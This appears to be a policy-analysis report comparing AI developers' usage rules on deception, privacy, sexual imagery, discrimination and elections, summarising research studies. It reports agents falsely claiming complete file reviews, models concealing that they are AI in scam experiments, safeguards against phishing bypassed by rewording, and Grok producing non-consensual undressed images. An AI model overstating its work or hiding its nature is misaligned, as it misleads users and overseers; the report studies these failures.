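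If a model misleads its own user, the user has broken no rule, so the company cannot enforce its usage policy against anyone. Developers have to address that problem through model behaviour policies, training and testing.

### Novelists, satirists and honest mistakes

Four of Google's five deception clauses apply only if the user acts "in order to deceive". Several of Anthropic's clauses don't specify a purpose. One bans creating or spreading "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues", and others use similar wording about people, events, laws and politics. Klyman found both approaches in 2024. AI21 Labs and Inflection banned misinformation outright, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates banned only verifiable disinformation meant to cause harm.

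Suppose a novelist writing a thriller asks for a newspaper article announcing that a vaccine causes blindness. Google's wording permits this because the novelist isn't trying to deceive anyone, and Google may also make exceptions for artistic work. Anthropic's health clause, read literally, forbids it. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" only in its clause on impersonation.

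Anthropic's and Google's impersonation rules both allow a satirist to write a mock speech by a government minister that is labeled as parody. If the satirist leaves off the label, Anthropic's exemption wouldn't apply, and Google would have to decide whether wanting to fool readers briefly counts as intent to deceive them.

The two policies differ most over honest mistakes. If someone believes that a herbal tea cures diabetes and writes a leaflet saying so, they don't intend to deceive and don't break Google's rule. They do break Anthropic's rule as worded, as does a user who repeats a false medical claim that Claude made up. Carson's definition of deception requires intent, which excludes honest mistakes, so by that definition Anthropic's clause is partly a rule about accuracy.

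Companies have practical reasons to leave intent out of a rule. A company can often check whether a claim is false, but it can rarely tell what a user means to do with it. A rule without intent also lets the company act against an anti-vaccine campaign whose members believe what they write. But novelists and mistaken users then have to trust the company not to enforce the rule literally. OpenAI takes a third approach in its clause on people's likenesses, which bans using them without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That test depends on the likely effect, so neither the truth of the content nor the user's purpose decides whether a use is banned.

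### Why companies write so much about deception

Klyman suggests that some developers respond to political and reputational risk, which fits the clauses on misleading the public better than the clauses on fraud. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) connected the company's work against covert influence campaigns to politics by introducing it with a reference to "this year of global elections". Reputation seems to matter too. In June 2026 OpenAI published a whole report on two propaganda operations that had reached almost nobody, so the size of the harm can't explain why they got their own report. Both operations attacked American technology policy, and one had links to accounts that spread false stories about OpenAI.

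The law and liability are enough to explain the bans on fraud, but early industry guidance also supported them. Klyman quotes recommendations that developers prohibit material harm "such as through spam, fraud, or astroturfing" (faking grassroots support). All three usually involve some deceit and are obvious ways to misuse a program that writes fluent text cheaply.

However, political risk doesn't reliably lead to long rules. OpenAI covers fraud and impersonation in one line, which it didn't list among the changes in its November 2026 update.

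### Requests that look innocent

A refusal test of deception works best when the deception is explicit in the prompt. The models that Tong and colleagues tested almost never failed on plain prompts for false and misleading information. But a propagandist who wants a fake article can ask for a news story in the same words a novelist would use. A student who plans to hand in an essay and one who wants an example to study may also type the same request.

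Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, measured how much this matters for scams. They studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations covering only the friendly stages, before anyone mentions investing on a fraudulent platform. They also generated 250 conversations of each of three other types. They then ran every message through three widely used filters. The table gives the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

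| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every flag on a romance-baiting conversation was a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's tool classed a fond joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. OpenAI's tool and Perspective screen mainly for toxic language, so it is unsurprising that they missed polite fraud. Llama Guard covers fraud, and it did well on tax scams, which are full of threats and demands. It failed on romance-baiting because each message was harmless on its own and the lie was about who was writing and why.

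### A week of chatting with a false friend

Gressel and colleagues also tested the friendly stages on real people. They recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online and gave each one two chat partners on WhatsApp for seven days. One was a person from the researchers' university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that split its messages into short bursts, added typos and waited before replying. Participants believed both were human. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade them to install a harmless app.

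Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (about ten) did so for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human. Participants also scored the AI higher on trust questionnaires (p = 0.007). One participant asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects.

The evidence for the gap in compliance is weaker than the evidence for the difference in trust. If the partners were equally persuasive, chance would produce a gap at least this large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many participants said yes to both partners. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may explain some of the difference. The human partners were not professional scammers, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

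The program had instructions not to reveal that it was an AI. The researchers tested how consistently models would follow these instructions by asking GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 attempts. Developers have since replaced all three models, but the result shows why requiring users to disclose the AI isn't enough. A scammer will ignore that rule, so the victim's only protection is a model that refuses to hide that it is an AI.

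In an earlier experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested a much shorter deception. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they sent phishing emails to 101 people in four randomly assigned groups and counted who clicked the link.

| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
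| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The experts wrote one email for their whole group of about 25, while the AI searched the web for each target's projects and colleagues. The study therefore compared two methods of attack, and the equal click rates don't show that the AI wrote as well as the experts from the same information. Participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they may have been more likely to click than most people. The models never refused to research a target, and simple rewording got around their safeguards against writing the emails.

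*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared real phishing emails with emails that AI wrote using public social media posts. Readers rated the AI's emails as better written and less suspicious, but the study didn't count clicks.

Models seem better at recognising a finished phishing email than at refusing to help write one. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. The legitimate sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would be too high for an ordinary inbox.

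### What companies catch

OpenAI's misuse reports describe real cases of deception. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including comment spam, deceptive employment schemes and a probable scam offering fake online tasks. *Scam operations* (2025) describes bans on fraud networks that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation, and that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. In cases from *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), AI may have made scammers' messages more engaging and "less obviously non-native". Translating and polishing text are also among the most common requests from honest users.

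OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked for short comments and cartoons arguing that data centres raise household electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted them beside links to real news stories. The content itself may reveal little about the deception, because a local campaigner could have asked for the same cartoon.

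OpenAI had other clues to the deception. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese, hid their location, and had ChatGPT edit work reports that discussed how to keep social media accounts from being detected. The model refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but it produced the comments about electricity. A refusal test would have counted that refusal as a success, but it probably wouldn't have included a request for the electricity comments. OpenAI banned the accounts and found that most of the posts got little or no engagement.

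Such reports can't show how much deception a company misses. Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people who had worked inside scam compounds, some of them as victims of trafficking, and all said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Operators who upload their own plans are also easier to catch than careful ones. A ban may only move the work to another AI model, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use several.

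### Models that overstate their own work

Evidence that a model misled its own user is often easier to find, because the developer or researcher has a record of what the model did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used such records to test 12 models working as agents. They gave each agent 100 to 519 files and asked for a one-page report, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs. The prompts did not pressure the agents to lie, and asked them to explain the scope of their review. The researchers counted a file as opened if the model had received even one line unique to that file.

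| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

The report was misleading in 622 of the 774 incomplete runs, or 80%. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full.

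The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 77%, but their users knew that somebody needed to look again.

Smyth and colleagues also required six of the models to share the work among subagents, which are copies or helpers that each take part of a task. The number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 in 600 runs because far fewer reviews were incomplete, even though the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

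The test does not show whether a model intends to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned that reports which sound complete earn higher marks in training, without anything like a plan to fool its user, but they did not test this. They note that when an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI responded by using impossible tasks in training and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later and still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs.

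The researchers designed the reviews to be long, tedious and demanding, so the rates would probably be lower on easier work. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Companies have since released newer models and now check for this behaviour themselves. Anthropic, for example, reports scores for "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 system cards.

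### Coverage, agreement and outcomes

Careful tests now exist for scams and agents' false reports, but all five of Smyth and colleagues' tasks involve reviewing files. Other researchers test whether a model will contradict its beliefs by first finding out what it believes, then pressuring it to say something else, and afterwards asking whether it was honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that about 83% of models gave way in such an experiment, and that larger models were not reliably more honest. Academic dishonesty is harder to cover because whether a student has cheated depends on the school's rules and on what the student does with the text.

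Smyth and colleagues had their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, assess eight times whether the agent in each incomplete run admitted to leaving files unread. All eight verdicts matched in 91% of cases. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that people would agree with it.

Labels for lying are less reliable. One dataset tests models with questions about dangerous science, on the assumption that a model may be lying if it answers correctly when the question sounds innocent but wrongly when it sounds harmful. *Did you lie?* (2026) had a second model recheck the answers marked as correct. The second model disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the marked answer is wrong, a response labelled as a lie may be correct.

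The link to outcomes is stronger for deception than for most other kinds of harm, because researchers can observe whether people install an app or click on a link, and can count the defects that a false report conceals. But these experiments measure what a model can do to people when it complies with a request. None of them shows that models with lower unsafe-response rates on deception prompts lead to fewer victims. Those rates and the number of victims might be unrelated because, as the romance-baiting results suggest, a scammer can get what they need without sending any prompt that a model should refuse.

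## Violations of rights

Most cases under the clauses on rights depend on consent or legal entitlement, and almost none depend on whether anyone suffers. If a stranger turns a woman's holiday photograph into a nude picture, he breaks the rules of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI even if she never finds out. If she asks for the same picture of herself, their rules on non-consensual imagery don't apply. Similarly, a publisher with a licence may print a novel that a pirate may not, though the text is the same.

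The four policies have 48 of these clauses between them.

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, surveillance and policing | 12 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Child sexual exploitation or abuse | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Sexual violence or sexual images of real people | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Discrimination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intellectual property | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Automated decisions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
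| Other or mixed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

Google's mixed clause covers privacy and intellectual property together. SpaceXSI's three other clauses concern defamation and acting on someone's behalf without authority.

### Privacy and surveillance

Most privacy clauses forbid ordinary activities only when they are done without permission. Anthropic bans collecting health data, biometric data or non-public contact details without permission, and tracking people's movements, messages or associations without their consent. It exempts journalism, as well as tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. OpenAI bans compiling or distributing people's private information without their authorisation and has no exemption for journalism. A reporter who uses ChatGPT to piece together a minister's hidden shareholdings could therefore break OpenAI's clause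 as worded.

Some rules depend on the user's purpose as well as on permission. Anthropic forbids unmasking an anonymous account only if the user intends to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the person behind it. Its clause on building profiles for sale applies only when the profile serves another prohibited use, so it may not cover ordinary data brokers.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well models can unmask people this way. They built test sets of profiles whose correct matches they already knew, for instance by pairing accounts on the forum Hacker News with LinkedIn pages. A model extracted identifying details from someone's posts, a search found similar profiles, and a model then reasoned about the best candidates. At its best, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it named were correct.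 The best older method, which used no language model, found almost none at that precision.

If 1,000 people had a match, the system would correctly identify 680 of them and name about 76 wrong people, who could face retaliation for what someone else wrote.

The experiment measured what models can do. A refusal test might miss the danger because extracting details from posts and comparing two profiles look like routine office work when a user asks for them separately. The low failure rate that Tong and colleagues found on plain privacy prompts is therefore weak evidence about how models handle a task split into innocent-looking steps.

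### The EU's prohibited practices

The EU's AI Act originally banned eight practices. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists them for its customers, and both companies' usage policies have some counterpart to each of the eight.

| Practice banned by the Act | OpenAI's usage policy | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | General ban on manipulating people | Ban on distorting behaviour by impairing decisions |
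| Exploiting vulnerable people | General ban | Ban that names age, disability and social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | Ban | Ban on scoring without notification or consent |
| Predicting crime from a profile alone | Ban in nearly the same words | Ban on predictive policing and on any decision in criminal justice |
| Scraping faces for recognition databases | Ban on such databases without consent | Ban on collecting biometric data without permission |
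| Inferring emotions at work or school | Ban with the same exceptions | Ban in all settings, with the same exceptions |
| Inferring race, beliefs or sexuality from biometric data | Ban on inferring sensitive attributes | Ban in nearly the same words |
| Live biometric identification in public by police | Ban for all users | Ban on biometric tracking without consent |

Several of the companies' bans are broader than the law's. For example, the Act lets police use live identification to look for a kidnapped child. OpenAI's clause has no such exception, though OpenAI can grant one to a partner.

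Anthropic also relies on consent where the Act doesn't. The Act bans social scores that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment, even when people are told about them. A landlord who openly scores tenants on their social media posts might satisfy Anthropic's clause and still break the law. Anthropic's exemption for analysis that people have agreed to might also allow emotion recognition on staff who sign a consent form. OpenAI's clause and the Act would still forbid it, which makes sense because an employee who needs the job can't easily refuse to sign.

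### Sexual images of real people

All four policies now have rules on non-consensual nudity, whereas the AIR 2024 study found such a rule only in Stability AI's policy. Some of the change is in wording. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presents the rule as an explicit statement of existing policy and announces no change in enforcement. OpenAI already had its clause in the October 2025 version.

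Anthropic's clause, the most detailed, covers making intimate images without consent, sharing them, threatening to share them and building tools to produce them. SpaceXSI forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that puts a real person in "an intimate or sexual context". The clause doesn't mention consent, but it comes under a heading on privacy and the right to publicity.

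The company's 2 January 2025 policy, from when it was still called xAI, had no clause on undressing. It banned violating a person's privacy, sexualising children and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". A user who put a classmate in a transparent bikini could have argued that the result wasn't pornographic. That argument is much harder to make under the newer wording.

The available dates don't show whether xAI banned undressing before or after the winter scandal over its Grok chatbot, or why. The clause appears in a copy of the rules captured on 12 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), a record in an archive of companies' terms. ConductAtlas (2026) dates the version before August's to 11 May, so the clause was probably in force by then. xAI may have added it earlier, because it seems to have revised its rules at least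 once before the scandal. Davidson and colleagues found a clause on high-stakes automated decisions in the terms they collected in November 2025, and the January 2025 policy has no such clause.

### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

In July 2025, xAI released an image and video tool for Grok with a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content, according to *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* (Duong, 2026). By late December, users were giving Grok photographs of women and asking it to undress them. Because Grok is built into the social network X, the resulting pictures could appear in public beside the original photographs.

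The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those people, 81% presented as women, and some were children. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent violation of the company's policy. The images were later removed.

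xAI's early response was to restrict who could use the feature. On 9 January, Grok announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. TechSpot found that editing remained available on X's desktop site and through a long press in its app, and that the standalone Grok app had not changed.

On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the block included paying users. X also promised to stop users from generating such images with Grok on X in places where the images were illegal. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that users could still undress people in existing photographs.

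Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had already opened a case on 12 January, described in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). California's attorney general was also investigating possible violations of state law, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform, months after the block. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, but it had made no finding on whether X broke the law. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom's powers are limited because the Online Safety Act covers sharing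 images on X but not creating them in the standalone Grok service.

xAI had banned sexualising children a year before the scandal, so at least where children were concerned, the failure was more in enforcing the policy than in writing it. Users who break a usage policy can lose their accounts, but these users could make a picture and post it within moments. Blocking the edit in the product protects the person in the photograph by preventing the picture from being made.

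### The EU's ban on nudification

The EU has put part of that duty on developers. A ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. Member states added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The recitals that explain the ban mention the spread of "nudification" applications but not Grok.

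The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans developers from selling a system intended to make such images. It also bans them from selling a general image tool if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the developer hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Those measures can include refusal training, filters and ways to report abuse. A business or other organisation using the system breaks the law only if it sets out to make the forbidden material.

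The law covers realistic images that show intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. Unlike SpaceXSI's clause, it leaves out partly nude images that show neither. Many of the Grok pictures put women in bikinis, so the new ban might not cover them, although other laws might.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers has barely begun. On the day the ban took effect, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest sites were still online, with millions of visitors from the EU.

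### Consent that a model cannot see

A model can't determine from a photograph and a line of text whether the person pictured has agreed to have the image altered. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a woman in a coat and asks to see her in a swimsuit. The user may be the woman herself, shopping for swimwear, or a man who found her picture online. A dataset can label the request as harmful only by adding details about who is asking, and a real user can omit those details or lie about them.

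Companies can avoid the problem by refusing everyone, which is roughly what X did for edits to revealing clothing, but this also blocks the shopper. For systems designed to make intimate images, the EU expects the developer to collect reliable proof of consent. Google lets people complain afterwards, when others may already have copies of the picture. People can use its form for misuse of a likeness to report that another user has generated or altered their image without their explicit consent, but not to ask Google to remove the picture.

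These choices also affect how to score a test. If a model refuses to edit the woman's photograph, a tester who imagines that a stranger sent the request will count the refusal as a success, while one who imagines that the shopper sent it will count it as over-refusal. Both may be right, since the prompt is the same in either case.

### Children

Children can't consent to sexual content about themselves, so developers don't need to know whether anyone consented. Anthropic bans sexualising minors, even in fiction or role-play. It also bans instructions for hiding abuse and content that impersonates a minor for grooming. OpenAI bans grooming, sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and sexual role-play by minors. OpenAI and SpaceXSI report abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, and Anthropic reports it to the relevant authorities.

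The clauses that cover invented children fit less well under rights violations, because no real child's rights are violated. EU lawmakers justify covering synthetic material partly by arguing that it risks normalising and perpetuating sexual violence against children, which is closer to an argument about societal harm.

The law makes these rules unusually hard to test. Testers who get an image model to fail may create illegal material in the process, so the McGill audit left the subject out. The new EU ban doesn't apply to legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so testers' legal position can still vary by country.

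Researchers can test written answers more easily, but their categories often hide the most important result. Tong and colleagues, for example, put sexual content and minors in a single category, so a failure could be an explicit scene between adults, which OpenAI's usage policy doesn't generally ban, or sexual content involving a child, which every developer forbids.

### Discrimination

Anthropic is the only one of the four companies with a specific clause on discrimination. It forbids discriminatory practices based on attributes such as race, religion, caste or disability. The other three cover discrimination less directly, through rules on illegal conduct, human rights or automated decisions.

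The best-known tests of bias use stylised questions. *BBQ* (2022), by Parrish, Chen and colleagues, describes two people from different social groups in a sentence or two and asks which of them did something bad. When the description doesn't contain enough information to decide, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model can learn to give that answer every time, and few employers ask questions in this form, so a good score may not show whether the model is biased when employers use it.

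In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models for bias in hiring. They gave models résumés with names that suggested the candidate's race and gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. In simple versions of the task, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, even when models were told not to discriminate.

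The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Anthropic's clause would forbid hiring on that basis, just as it would forbid favouring white candidates or men. A test for insulting stereotypes alone would have missed this bias. Developers have since released newer models, so the 12-point figure may be out of date, but such a test would probably still miss bias of this kind.

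### Copyright

Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI forbid users to infringe intellectual property, and OpenAI mentions it in a clause on hacking and damage to property. A text alone doesn't show whether it infringes, because that depends on who owns it, whether the user has a licence and whether an exception applies, such as one for quotation or teaching.

Researchers can measure something narrower, which is whether a model reproduces a protected work word for word. For *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues cut books into short passages. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so for it to reach one half, the model must on average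 be almost certain of each one:

0.5^(1/50) ≈ 98.6%

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed this demanding test for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, while an earlier Llama model of similar size passed it for only 4.4%. Most of the models tested had not memorised most of the books. Results varied so much between books and models that a single copyright score would be misleading.

The method avoids disagreement between judges because a computer can check whether 50 tokens match. But it measures memorisation, not infringement, since quoting 50 tokens in a review is usually lawful. It also shows the limits of a rule addressed to users, because the developer chose the training data that made the model able to recite a chapter of Harry Potter, while users can decide what to do with the text.

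### Does human review protect people?

Most companies allow a model to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home if a person checks the result. Google forbids unsupervised decisions only when they materially damage someone's rights. OpenAI's rule, which it clarified in November 2026, covers transactions and submissions as well as decisions. SpaceXSI forbids high-stakes automated decisions but doesn't mention review, so it is unclear how much human involvement would make a decision acceptable.

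Anthropic's requirements are the strictest of the four. Its policy calls for qualified review and disclosure, as it does for medical advice, and the reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation. OpenAI's clause doesn't require disclosure, so applicants may not know that a model ranked their application, and would then have little reason to ask whether it made a mistake.

Human review protects equal treatment only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the model. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Trained recruiters might resist better, but this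 is strong evidence that adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself remove a model's bias.

Anthropic also exempts some decisions from review if they are wholly favourable to the person, such as granting a public benefit. This spares applicants a pointless wait, but favouring some people can discriminate against others. Suppose a model handles benefit claims from two equally deserving groups of 1,000 people. It approves 800 claims from one group and 600 from the other, and human reviewers then approve half of the rest. The first group ends up with 900 approvals and the second with 800.

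| Group | Approved by the model | Approved on review | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| B | 600 | 200 | 800 |

The reviewers treat every file they see the same way, yet group A still ends up with 100 more approvals. Someone can detect the problem only by comparing the groups, which requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

Checking for discrimination can conflict with privacy because it can require sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow developers and businesses to process this data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendments also postponed the Act's main requirements for AI used in areas such as employment and education from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, company rules on human review will matter more, although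 existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

### What the tests can establish

Refusal datasets, especially AIR-Bench, include many written requests that openly invade someone's privacy. They include far fewer requests for images of real people or for decisions about them, and the wording of these requests may be innocent. Almost no public tests cover images of child abuse, so outsiders have to rely mostly on developers and the authorities.

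Judges can agree on what is in a picture or whether two passages match, but they can't reliably agree on whether a right has been violated unless the test specifies who consented, who owns the work or who will review the decision. Adding those facts to a prompt makes the scoring more consistent, but it also gives the model information it often won't have in ordinary use.

Sexual images have an unusually direct link to harm. When a model undresses a real person without consent, the image is itself a violation, so researchers don't have to trace what happens next. People therefore learned more from a count of Grok's public images than they could have from a refusal rate. The link is less direct for discrimination, because a biased hiring recommendation does harm only if an employer follows it. Employers know what the model recommended and whom they interviewed, but they rarely publish either.

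## Harm to society

Five of the 175 clauses in the four usage policies are mainly about harm to society. Four of the five are in Anthropic's policy and one is in OpenAI's. The number is low partly because companies write their rules about what one user does, and one user rarely damages a society alone.

### Four hard cases

Suppose someone sends a neighbour a text falsely saying that the local polling station has closed. The message is a deception, and any further harm falls on one identifiable person, the neighbour, who may not vote as a result.

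A clause against sending a false text about an election to a million people falls under deception, because each message is a lie. It also falls under societal harm, because the damage to the election affects everyone.

An attack on a power grid also hurts identifiable people, such as a patient whose ventilator loses power. It hurts them by disabling a shared system, whereas a bombing injures people directly.

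Government censorship is harder to classify because it violates the critic's rights and also keeps the critic's arguments from readers. Anthropic forbids users to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization", and this clause is counted under rights violations with the rest of its heading. A coder who gave priority to the harm to readers would classify it as societal harm, which would leave rights violations and deception with 20 clauses each in Anthropic's policy.

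### The threshold problem

The million messages are an example of a threshold problem, in which each act does almost no damage but enough of them together do a great deal. Suppose a candidate leads by 2,000 votes, and each false message has a 1% chance of keeping one of that candidate's supporters at home. If 3,000 users send 100 messages each, then on average:

3,000 users × 100 messages × 1% = 3,000 lost votes

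The candidate has lost the lead, yet the average user took away only one vote. An employee who reviewed any one of these accounts would see a minor offence, and banning that user would not change the result. Banning half of the users in advance would cut the loss to 1,500 votes and keep the candidate ahead, but the company would have to recognise the accounts as parts of one problem.

This case is easier than most because lying to voters breaks a rule even when someone does it once. In other cases, the separate acts often break no rule. Surveillance is one example. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but a powerful model can assemble them into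 a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, across a whole population.

A usage policy applies to each user separately, so it does little to prevent harm that comes from many users' combined actions. Companies can look for links between accounts, as OpenAI did with the covert campaign about data centres. But the people behind that campaign had uploaded their own work reports, and 3,000 volunteers with no common organiser would leave no such evidence. Attacks on infrastructure are easier to address this way because a single intrusion can black out a city, so banning one user or refusing one request can prevent the whole harm.

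### Elections and campaigns

A policy can deal with a threshold by writing scale into the rule. OpenAI's usage policy bans "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", which on its own would stop a candidate from drafting a speech with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* makes the clause much narrower by defining campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure.

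Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company also once had a broad ban, covering all lobbying and campaign content, because it didn't know how AI-generated material would affect democracy. Users complained that this blocked policy research, civic education and political writing as well. Since September 2025, Anthropic has instead prohibited uses that deceive voters or disrupt elections.

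| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech for a candidate to deliver | Allowed | Allowed if honest |
| Send 100,000 honest campaign emails | Banned | No election clause against it, unless the emails hide that they are automated |
| Run a public campaign chatbot | Banned | Allowed if honest and if it discloses that it is an AI |
| Decide which voters get which message | Banned | Not mentioned in the election clauses |
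| Fake an endorsement | Banned | Banned |
| Give voters the wrong polling day | Banned | Banned |

The fourth row is odd because Anthropic said in its 2025 announcement that it would still restrict voter targeting, but none of the five election clauses in the current policy mentions it. A campaign that tracked people's online activity without their consent would, however, break the clause on surveillance.

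The two companies disagree about whether sending honest messages in large volumes is harmful. Anthropic objects to deception, so volume matters mainly when someone conceals that a machine is sending the messages. OpenAI restricts even truthful messages, including those that a person reads before they go out. It says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason supports a temporary rule, but the page sets no date for reviewing it.

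OpenAI's version handles the threshold better but still leaves it partly unclear. Campaigns are supposed to ask whether they are building a workflow that produces messages at scale or automates their delivery, so staff can judge the set-up without weighing each message. But the policy gives no number, and its list of banned items includes "posts" and "comments", so a volunteer who wants one post for one candidate can't be sure whether it is allowed. The workflow test also misses the case where 3,000 volunteers each ask for one post, which produces messages at scale without a workflow.

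### Infrastructure, censorship and surveillance by the state

Anthropic forbids users to help destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, including water treatment, medical devices, emergency services and transport. It separately bans breaking into election, healthcare or financial systems and interfering with military bases. OpenAI has no clause specifically against attacking infrastructure, but its general ban on destroying or breaching "another's system or property" covers infrastructure such as power stations along with personal property. OpenAI mentions infrastructure only in a list of areas where a person must review a model's high-stakes actions, a rule that guards against accidents more than attacks.

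Anthropic's ban on censorship exempts content moderation. A social network may use Claude to find posts that break the network's own rules, but not posts that a ministry wants removed. OpenAI has no clause on censorship, though its ban on interfering with people's "exercise of human rights" could cover it.

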